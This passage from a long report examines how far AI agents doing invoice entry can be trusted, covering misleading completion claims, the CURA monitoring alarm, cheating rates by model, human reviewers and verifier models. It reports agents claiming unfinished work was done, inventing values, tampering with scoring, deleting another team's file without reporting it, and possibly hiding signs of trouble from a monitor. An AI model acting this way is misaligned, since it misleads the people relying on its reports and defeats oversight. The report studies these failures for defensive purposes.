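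In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate reading to other agents in half of 1,200 runs and prohibited it in the rest. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent. The department could therefore reduce the number of skipped invoices by splitting the batch among several agents, but it would still have to count the entries itself.

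An agent can open a file without reading what is there. When asked to check a single faulty proof, some agents restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified the proof. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the agents may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. Similarly, if a supplier's bills are usually due after 30 days, an invoice agent might assume that a new bill is too, and report that it had checked the due date even though the bill gives a different one.

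One possible cause of misleading reports is training that rewards them for looking complete. OpenAI has tried to counter this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI introduced this method, but they still gave misleading reports on 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

These were file reviews in programming tools, not browser tasks, and the researchers designed them to make thorough work tedious, so the rates for copying invoices could be much lower. Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times whether each incomplete report was misleading. It gave the same verdict every time for 91 per cent of the reports, but it could still have been consistently too strict. The twelve models didn't include the newest ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

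### An alarm that adds up small signs

Because completion claims are unreliable, Kumar and colleagues built CURA, a program that watches a run from outside and raises an alarm when the agent's behaviour looks unlike a successful run. It doesn't ask the agent anything or call another language model. After each step, it measures six things:

- how often the agent has recently written about difficulty or a change of approach
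- how unusual the step was for its type, judging by its duration, the amount of text and the change on the screen
- how far the next screen differed from a prediction based on successful runs
- how much text the model produced
- how the agent's visits were spread over different screens
- how new the current screen was

CURA compares each measurement with its normal range in successful runs, then adds the six results into a score, S(t), for step t. Most signals raise the score when they are unusually high, but a new screen lowers it, because an agent that keeps returning to old screens is more likely to be stuck. The program then updates a running total:

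W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + S(t) − k)

The total starts at zero and can't fall below it. Subtracting a constant k of 0.5 at every step keeps small random deviations from building up. One odd step therefore rarely causes an alarm, but several in a short time do. The alarm threshold in the main test was 16.97.

Suppose the agent is entering an invoice and the form's date picker doesn't respond. The scores in this example are invented.

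| Step | What happens | S(t) | W(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the invoice | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | It types the amount | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | It clicks the date picker and nothing happens | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | It clicks again | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | It writes "not working" and tries the keyboard | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| 6 | It fills in the tax without trouble | −0.5 | 10.0 |
| 7 | It returns to the date picker | 4.0 | 13.5 |
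| 8 | It clicks once more | 4.2 | 17.2 |

At step 8, the total exceeds 16.97 and CURA raises an alarm. If the agent had typed 1,234.50 instead of 1,284.50 at step 2, the score would probably have been the same, because typing a wrong amount looks like typing the right one.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs. They started with a high value and lowered it for as long as a statistical test gave 95 per cent confidence that no more than a chosen share of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. They measured separately how many failures the alarm catches, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

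| Permitted false-alarm rate | Threshold | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Median warning before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

With the middle threshold, the alarm flagged 30 of the 71 failures and 19 of the 290 successes, so about three in five alarms were real. That share depends heavily on how often the agent fails. If only 5 per cent of runs failed, 1,000 runs would produce about 21 real alarms and 62 false ones. The absence of an alarm was also weak evidence of success, since 41 of the 312 runs without one failed (13 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of all runs).

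### What to do when the alarm sounds

The simplest response is to stop the run. With a similar threshold, this cut the text the model produced by 28 per cent, but it reduced the share of fully completed tasks from 80.3 to 72.3 per cent, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. In the invoice job, stopping would also leave a partly entered batch in the accounting system.

Kumar and colleagues got better results by using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to review the task, the plan, the recent steps and the screen. It could then give the agent a short correction or make it plan again, at most twice. They reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks using the most sensitive of the three thresholds. The alarm triggered the stronger model on 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 succeeded.

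They also reran the 46 successful tasks that the alarm had wrongly flagged, and eight failed the second time. Counting both groups, the mean score rose from 82.9 to 86.8, with Opus 5 involved in about a quarter of all tasks. Some of the improvement may have come from trying again rather than from the stronger model's advice. Kumar and colleagues consider 13 changed results consistent with ordinary variation between runs.

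A much simpler measure, the total amount of text the agent produced, would have identified failures after the run nearly as well as CURA's overall risk score. Given one failed and one successful run picked at random, CURA's score ranks the failed one higher about 83 per cent of the time. The amount of text does so 80 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be chance, and the number of steps alone does so 70 per cent of the time.

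CURA had a clearer advantage during the run. It caught 42.3 per cent of failures with 6.6 per cent false alarms, while an alarm that sounded at step 40 caught 33.8 per cent with 6.9 per cent false alarms. For a department without researchers, a step limit may still be the better choice because anyone can set one. The limit would have to apply to each invoice, since a batch of 400 always takes many steps.

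### Quick errors that leave no trace

The alarm worked best on failures where the agent struggled for a long time. It flagged 17 of the 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. In the failures it missed, the agent typically finished quickly, with little repetition, and confidently claimed success. An agent that misread a digit or chose the wrong supplier would usually fail in this way.

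A wrong plan can be just as hard to detect. In one document-editing task, the agent planned its changes around mistaken assumptions about the required style and carried them out smoothly. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. The same agent scored 0.99 when given correct content, and its behaviour showed nothing unusual in either run. An invoice agent working from the mistaken assumption that every supplier puts the month first could enter 40 wrong dates just as smoothly.

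We can estimate how the alarm might perform on invoices by treating each invoice as a separate run. In the browser tasks, it flagged two of nine failures and one of 37 successes. At those rates, in a batch with five wrong invoices, it would flag about one of them, along with 11 correct ones. Checking those 12 invoices would take only four minutes, but four errors would remain. The estimate rests on very few browser tasks, and it probably overstates how well the alarm would catch misread digits.

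The department would also have to set its own threshold. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the model that made the plans, the old threshold produced three times as many false alarms. Setting a new one requires runs that someone has confirmed to be successful. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 10 per cent of successful runs would trigger a false alarm, the department would need at least 29 successful runs, all without an alarm. It could treat each invoice as a run, since nearly 99 per cent of invoices would be right at the error rate assumed earlier, whereas almost no whole batch would be free of errors. Someone would first have to compare the invoices with the portal.

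All these results come from agents that weren't trying to avoid setting off the alarm. An agent could lower its score by writing less and never mentioning trouble. Kumar and colleagues advise against training an agent to satisfy its monitor, because that could teach it to hide the signs of its errors while still making them.

### How often agents cheat

Some agents take a shortcut even though they know, or could easily find out, that they haven't done what the user wanted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often this happens on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted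 a file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The table gives the share of runs that involved cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios. The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
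|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model clearly matters, and a department could reasonably rule out the worst performers. The best results are also encouraging because they suggest that some models may rarely invent due dates, since making up a value to get past a required field is a shortcut of this kind. But a low cheating rate is little evidence that an agent will read digits correctly. An agent that types 1,234.50 because it misread the invoice isn't cheating, and it hasn't detected an error that it could report.

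Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reliably reveal cheating either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. These were cybersecurity tests, where the boundaries may be less obvious than in accounting work.

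### What would settle the question for data entry

None of these studies measured how often an agent warns the user about a wrong value it has copied through a browser. Researchers could test this directly by extending the trial described earlier, in which the agent enters already checked invoices in a test copy of the accounting system. For every wrong, missing or duplicate entry, they would record whether the agent's final message mentioned it, whether the trace contained a warning sign and whether an alarm such as CURA's sounded. They would need the same information for correct entries, because an agent could catch every error without saving any work by marking all 400 invoices as doubtful.

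The test should vary the closing instruction. Asking the agent to "report when done" invites it to claim success, while asking it to list every unreadable, missing or guessed value makes problems easier to admit. The test should also include scans, ambiguous dates and invoices without a due date, since an agent may readily report a blank field but not a digit it has confidently misread.

One month's batch would be too small, because an agent that reported none of its five errors might still report up to 45 per cent of errors in the long run. To estimate the share of errors reported to within about ten percentage points, the researchers would need around 96 errors, or 20 batches at the assumed error rate, and more if the errors came in clusters. They could reach that number sooner by including a larger proportion of difficult invoices, but would then have to report results for easy and difficult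 invoices separately.

Suppose that in such a test an agent flagged 90 per cent of its wrong invoices and only 5 per cent of its correct ones. The employee would then have about 24 invoices to check per batch, which would take eight minutes, and about one wrong value would remain in every two batches on average. That would be a strong argument for light supervision. If the agent flagged only one wrong invoice in five, about four errors per batch would remain, and the department would still need to check the unflagged entries.

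## Whether people who review a run find the errors

If the agent doesn't flag its wrong entries and software has no second record to compare them with, a person has to find them. In the invoice job, the employee would open the trace or a summary of the run after the agent finishes, then decide whether to accept the work.

In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies of how well people find errors when they review an agent's run. The studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft Research prototype described earlier. Each had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

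### Three tasks at once

In the first study, each participant gave the agent three tasks at once, much as the accounts employee might leave it running while doing other work. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so a wrong result means that neither the agent nor the participant corrected the error.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
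| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website to an alphabetical list | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These figures exclude attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems. The researchers marked generously, for example by accepting default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

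In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got the correct answer. Like an invented due date, an estimated ticket price fills a gap with a number that looks normal. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

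Many errors remained in the study even though participants had every opportunity to correct them. The study had no group in which the agent worked alone, so it can't show how many errors the participants prevented.

### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants found the full trace wordy, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" summary briefly explained the answer, with links to the evidence. A "specification" listed the task's requirements, with ticks beside those the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

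Each participant judged nine finished answers, six of them wrong, and could open the full trace at any time.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Participants did best with the specification, but they also took longest with it and went back to the full trace more often. Each kind of summary had its own tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. The percentages for wrong answers represent only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23.

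The list of assumptions was popular, and two participants used it to find errors. For the invoice job, the list could include the agent's date rule, as the log described earlier would. A flowchart would show the agent opening an invoice, copying six fields and pressing Save, whether it typed 1,284.50 or 1,234.50.

### Faster review, but the same number of missed errors

The third study tested an improved version of the specification against Magentic-UI's usual display. Clicking a requirement or assumption now took the reader to the matching passage and screenshot in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

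| Measure | Usual display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely results are spread. This makes it possible to compare effects on things measured in different units, such as seconds and confidence ratings. For two separate groups of results, the formula is:

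g = *J* × (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, *s* is their combined standard deviation, and *J* is a correction for small samples. For the time taken, *s* is about 61.7 seconds and *J* about 0.97, so g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.65. The minus sign means that people were faster with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. (The accuracy figure uses a variant for comparing the same people under two conditions.)

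The confidence intervals are wide because the study was small. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time, and the interval for confidence barely excludes zero.

The small rise in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that participants wrongly rejected two right answers with the usual display and none with the new one, but caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. In an accounts department, this would mean that people raised slightly fewer false alarms but approved just as many wrong entries, and felt surer of them.

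The earlier calculation of errors left after two checks used a catch rate of 80 per cent for the separate reviewer. If the reviewer caught 54 per cent, the rate in this study, the 0.48 errors per batch left by the row-by-row comparison would fall to 0.22 instead of 0.096. Judging a web search is a different task from checking an invoice, but 80 per cent may be optimistic for a reviewer who works from a trace.

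### Why a sensible process hides a wrong result

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often gave the agent's process as their reason. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A reasonable process is weak evidence that copied figures are correct, because an agent that misreads a digit usually does everything else properly.

Checking every step instead would take a reviewer too long. If the agent takes five screenshots per invoice, as assumed earlier, looking at all 2,000 for five seconds each takes two hours and 47 minutes, longer than comparing every entry directly with its invoice. In that case the trace is of little use for finding wrong values, though it may still help to explain them.

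Summaries shorten the work by leaving out details, which may include the error. The researchers based the specification's green ticks on the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A log that the agent writes itself can also wrongly record a requirement as met.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports similar habits among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

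Better explanations won't necessarily help reviewers find errors. According to research reviewed in *Waypoint* (2026), explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is right, but showing sources can help them judge when to rely on it. This is another reason to use the side-by-side prompt described earlier.

People who watch a run live can also miss what the agent does. Many browser agents show their written plan in one panel and the browser in another. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly.

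### Older research on watching machines

Psychologists found much the same difficulties in factories and cockpits decades ago. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators who oversee automatic equipment in industrial plants. Earlier experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked well for a long time.

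Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge notes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The same inattention may help explain why the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

Bainbridge also argues that a person can't check a fast computer's decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem "acceptable". The participants who accepted a process because it seemed reasonable were doing roughly this. The argument applies less to invoices, because a person can check the exact amount against the original, although it is hard to get them to do this carefully 2,400 times.

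The same article recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A browser agent that enters a plausible but wrong amount and reports success fails in a way that is hard to notice.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, where people monitor a machine too little. It arises when other tasks compete for their attention, as when an employee hands invoices to an agent in order to do other work. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

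The other problem is automation bias, which can make people miss faults the machine didn't flag and follow its wrong advice. Training and instructions don't prevent this, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals. A second approver may therefore add less protection than the department expects if both people start from the same convincing summary.

### Checking the wrong thing

A recent experiment suggests that reviewers don't miss errors out of laziness. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

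Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent). The researchers traced what happened in each case.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
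| Fixed the fault | 28 |

People did some checking of their own in all but six cases, but a check can miss an error. One program added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, an accounts employee who checks only the batch total can miss an invoice that the agent entered under the wrong supplier.

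Participants' confidence was again a poor guide to whether they had fixed the fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the faults and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that someone who knows the suppliers would review a run better than someone who knows the agent.

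Participants were more careful after seeing the agent fail openly, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In a batch with five wrong invoices out of 400, though, dozens of correct ones will usually separate one error from the next.

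Feedback had a more promising effect. After three tasks, participants saw which of their programs were correct, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. This seems to contradict the older finding that training doesn't prevent automation bias. Participants may have improved because they had begun to expect tricks. One said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice with the tasks may also have helped, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasted beyond the session.

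### Reviewing the plan or stepping in

Since finished work is hard to review, a company might ask the employee to review the plan instead. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers already oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

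*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) offers some evidence on what plan review achieves. In its experiment, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both, and some could do neither.

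Many participants trusted plans that were flawed but looked sensible. One such plan put two actions into a single step, so the agent left out a transaction. No run of this task succeeded without editing, compared with 10 per cent with editing. But editing also made good plans worse. On a task where the agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time without editing, its success rate fell to 75 per cent when people could edit the plan.

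Correcting actions during the run was somewhat more useful. On a travel task, the agent had a good plan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Without help, 6 per cent of runs succeeded, compared with 23 per cent when people could step in. Across all six tasks, however, neither kind of involvement clearly improved the results, and doing both took more mental effort. The agents of early 2025 were also much weaker than today's, which plan well more often and leave people less to correct.

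Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found a related pattern with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when oversight was built around a plan, but people's ability to correct such actions once they were visible improved less. For the invoice job, approving the date rules beforehand may therefore prevent some errors, but it won't make the employee much better at finding the rest.

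### What only a person can decide

Some of the disagreements in the Microsoft studies came from participants relaxing or changing their requests, rather than from errors. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing and considered five "probably good enough". Others added dishes after seeing the menu or changed the format of the list after receiving it. When a restaurant's website had technical trouble, one participant asked for a comparison of several sellers instead.

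In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day. Three participants noticed, and each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. No program could have determined which was right before the person had decided. The agent also had to make an assumption about whether the family lived in Washington state, which affects the price. It assumed they didn't when pricing the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, but assumed they did when pricing a children's museum that lists all its prices on one page.

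This is the best argument for keeping a person in the review, and it will hold however accurate agents become. The invoice job involves fewer such choices, because an amount of 1,284.50 is correct whatever the employee prefers. But the employee may have to decide whether to accept an invoice without a due date, or which month to assign a cost that covers two months. If the agent listed its assumptions, the employee would see these questions without having to read 2,400 values.

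### An experiment with planted errors

None of these studies had accounts staff check their own company's data under a deadline, month after month. Professionals might do much better than the participants, since they know the suppliers, are responsible for the accounts and often only have to compare two numbers. But they might also do worse, because errors would be much rarer. Half of the answers in the third Microsoft study were wrong, whereas only about one invoice in 80 would be wrong at the error rate assumed earlier, so someone who approved every invoice without looking would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

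Time pressure and routine could make this worse. In interviews before their experiment, people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well before. *Waypoint* also cites research that followed software developers over time. As the developers saw more code changes written by agents, they approved more of them and wrote fewer comments. They may have become less careful, or the code may have improved.

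Researchers could settle much of this by planting errors in real bookkeeping work. Accounts employees at several companies would each review 100 agent-entered invoices a week for 12 weeks, in a test copy of their own accounting system. On average, 1.25 of the 100 would have a planted error of one of the seven kinds described earlier. If the error was a skipped invoice, that invoice would be missing from the system. The employees would know that errors might be planted, but not when or how many, and some weeks would have none. They would do the reviews alongside their normal work and finish them before the weekly payment run.

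The researchers would randomly assign each employee to one of four ways of reviewing:

- the agent's completion claim and full trace
- a checklist of requirements and assumptions
- each entry beside an image of the original invoice
- only the differences found by a comparison program, plus the invoices it couldn't read

A fifth group could have an AI assistant to question. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar comparison. Machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors in a paper written by an agent, some with an auditing agent and others without any AI tools.

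The main result would be the share of planted errors that each group found, separately for each kind of error. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure because nearly all the invoices are right. The researchers would also record false alarms, time spent and reviewers' confidence. They would compare the first four weeks with the last four to see whether attention declines. With 20 people in each group, each period would contain about 100 planted errors per group. That is just enough for a good chance of detecting a fall in the share found from 70 to 50 per cent, if the errors are independent. They would not be fully independent, because some reviewers are more careful than others, so the study would need more people.

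Half of each group could learn every week which errors they had missed. This would show whether people still improve after feedback, as they did in the programming experiment, when errors are rare. Someone outside the study would have to keep the list of planted errors and make sure none reached the live accounts.

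## Whether a second model can judge finished work

Human reviewers miss many errors, and careful reviewing uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. A company can instead give the finished run to a verifier, a model that judges whether the agent carried out the instruction. Because a verifier checks the result, while CURA's alarm looked for signs of struggle during the run, it may notice that an agent typed 1,234.50 instead of 1,284.50 even if the agent showed no sign of struggling.

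A verifier can pass a failed run as successful, which is a false acceptance (papers usually call it a false positive). It can also reject a good run, and then someone has to check work that was already right.

### The first large test

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 model judges with six human experts, who labelled 1,302 runs by web agents on tasks ranging from online shopping to business software. The main measure was each judge's precision, the share of the runs it accepted that had really succeeded.

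No judge was correct for more than 70 per cent of the runs it accepted as successful. The benchmarks' own fixed rules were correct for 83.8 per cent of the runs they accepted, but they accepted only 55.9 per cent of the successful runs. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it.

The judges often accepted what the agent wrote as true. In one task, an agent had to filter a list by an ID number, failed several times and then reported success. The judge repeated the claim and judged the run successful, although no filter was active. Judges were even worse at identifying unrequested actions. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7 per cent of the time.

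These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and later verifiers do much better.

### Microsoft's Universal Verifier

In April 2026, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, presented the Universal Verifier, developed mainly at Microsoft Research. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model turns the instruction into a list of separate criteria, without seeing the run. In an earlier version, one model wrote and scored the criteria together, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had met.
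2. The model scores the criteria using only the agent's text and actions.
3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each.
4. It examines those screenshots and scores the criteria again. If the agent's claims and the screenshots disagree, the screenshots count.
5. It searches the run for lasting changes that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
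6. It decides separately whether the user's goal was achieved.

The criteria produce a process score, which measures how well the agent worked, and the last step judges the outcome. If the supplier portal is offline and the agent reports this clearly, it can get full marks for process but still fail on outcome, because the invoices aren't in the accounting system.

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft browser agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs and outside annotators labelled 106. The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two earlier judges. Each earlier judge was tested with its original model and with the newer model that the Universal Verifier uses.

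| Verifier | False acceptance, 140 runs | False acceptance, 106 runs | Good runs rejected, 140 runs | Good runs rejected, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |
| WebJudge, original model | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, newer model | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| WebVoyager's judge, original model | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, newer model | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |

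The Universal Verifier wrongly accepted 1 to 8 per cent of failed runs, compared with at least 22 and 45 per cent for the two older judges. Part of that gap comes from the Universal Verifier's newer underlying model. When WebJudge used the same model, it wrongly accepted 7 per cent of failures in the first set, but it also rejected more than half of the good runs. The Universal Verifier's design clearly helps, though the verifier still rejects nearly a third of good runs.

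The verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The verifier scored 0.64 on the first set and 0.58 on the second, where two human annotators scored between 0.53 and 0.57 with each other.

The kappa of 0.58 is inflated, however, because the outside annotators saw the verifier's verdict before giving their final answer. When they judged without it, kappa was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62 per cent of the runs they considered successful. After reading its reasons, annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure.

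Some of these changes corrected mistakes. One annotator had accepted an agent's pick as the cheapest used Porsche until the verifier flagged a cheaper one on the same results page. But automation bias may explain other changes, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that every change was right.

The outcome verdict assumes that small deviations, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, are acceptable, because Rosset and colleagues expect most users to forgive them. That assumption is unsuitable for accounting, so a department that used this verifier for its accounts would have to instruct it to require amounts that are exact to the cent.

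### Google's VeriCUA

Screenshots can also mislead a verifier when the agent never saves its work. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of an agent that types the right formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before saving.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier from Google and the University of Hong Kong that can check files and databases as well as the screen. It separates "asserted" from "attested" evidence. The agent's claim that it finished the task is asserted, and so is a screenshot taken before an action, because it shows only what the agent was about to do. A stored file, a database record or a screenshot taken after the action is attested. VeriCUA can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but not to establish that the agent met a requirement.

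VeriCUA first explores the application to learn where its data is stored. It then writes a list of requirements and tests each one with read-only checks, such as opening a file or querying a database. It counts a requirement as met after one confirmation from stored data, but as unmet only after two separate contradictions. VeriCUA accepts the run if every mandatory requirement is met and rejects it if any is unmet. Otherwise it abstains.

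In one test, a user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Two verifiers accepted the run, but a third, VeriCUA, found the extra files in the phone's storage. It could catch a duplicate invoice the same way.

Sun and colleagues compared it with a judge that sees only the final screenshot and with a checking program that a model writes for each task. The table shows the share of failed runs that each method accepted.

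| Test | Final-screenshot judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Cases VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The generated program had full access to the phone or computer but did little better than the screenshot judge, and slightly worse on phones. One reason is that it sometimes looked for data in the wrong place. A verifier therefore needs the location of the relevant record as well as access to stored data.

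VeriCUA's advantage also comes partly from being allowed to abstain, which the researchers counted as a rejection. The other two systems had to give a verdict every time. When VeriCUA gave a verdict on OSWorld tasks, it was right in 88.7 per cent of cases.

Sun and colleagues also tested VeriCUA on AndroidWorld with and without access to stored data. It wrongly accepted three of 41 failed runs either way. But it decided only 45 per cent of cases from the screen alone, compared with 82 per cent when it could also read files and databases. In that test, stored data mainly helped it confirm good work.

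The OSWorld figure may overstate how often VeriCUA accepts failed runs. About 18 of its 28 false acceptances were runs that the benchmark's own program had wrongly marked as failures. Without them, the rate would be about 5 per cent. The same correction might also lower the screenshot judge's rate, so the corrected figure can't be compared with 27.9 per cent.

### Two verifiers on the same invoice

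Suppose a verifier has only screenshots of the agent entering invoice INV-0457. If one clearly shows 1,284.50 on the invoice and another shows 1,234.50 in the form, the verifier can find the error. The Universal Verifier has caught similar errors. One agent had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron", and another had reported a gain of 6.2 per cent where the source gave 2.8.

The screenshots given to a second model to verify the work may not contain the evidence it needs. If the agent corrects an invoice amount and leaves without saving, the last image of the form still shows the right figure. If the due date is on a second page that the agent never opened, no image shows it. To discover a skipped invoice, the verifier needs images of the whole list on the portal, but only a few rows of a long list are visible at a time.

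A verifier that can read the accounting system can look up the stored amount, search for a second entry with the same number and count the entries. To check the amount, it also needs access to the portal or a reliable copy of the invoice.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron that combines the two sources. In the paper's example, an agent reports that it has updated a spending report. The saved report gives a total of $1,147 for Amazon, but the account data in the trace add up to $1,832.48. One model finds both figures and records where each came from. A separate check then goes back to those places and confirms the figures before Sauron marks the total as wrong.

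Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists its evidence, so an accountant could see three weeks later which two figures the verifier had compared.

The researchers tested Sauron by planting faults in the runs of personal-assistant agents and pairing each faulty run with a clean version. Sauron detected 97 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 per cent of the clean runs. These are excellent results, but the test covered only planted faults.

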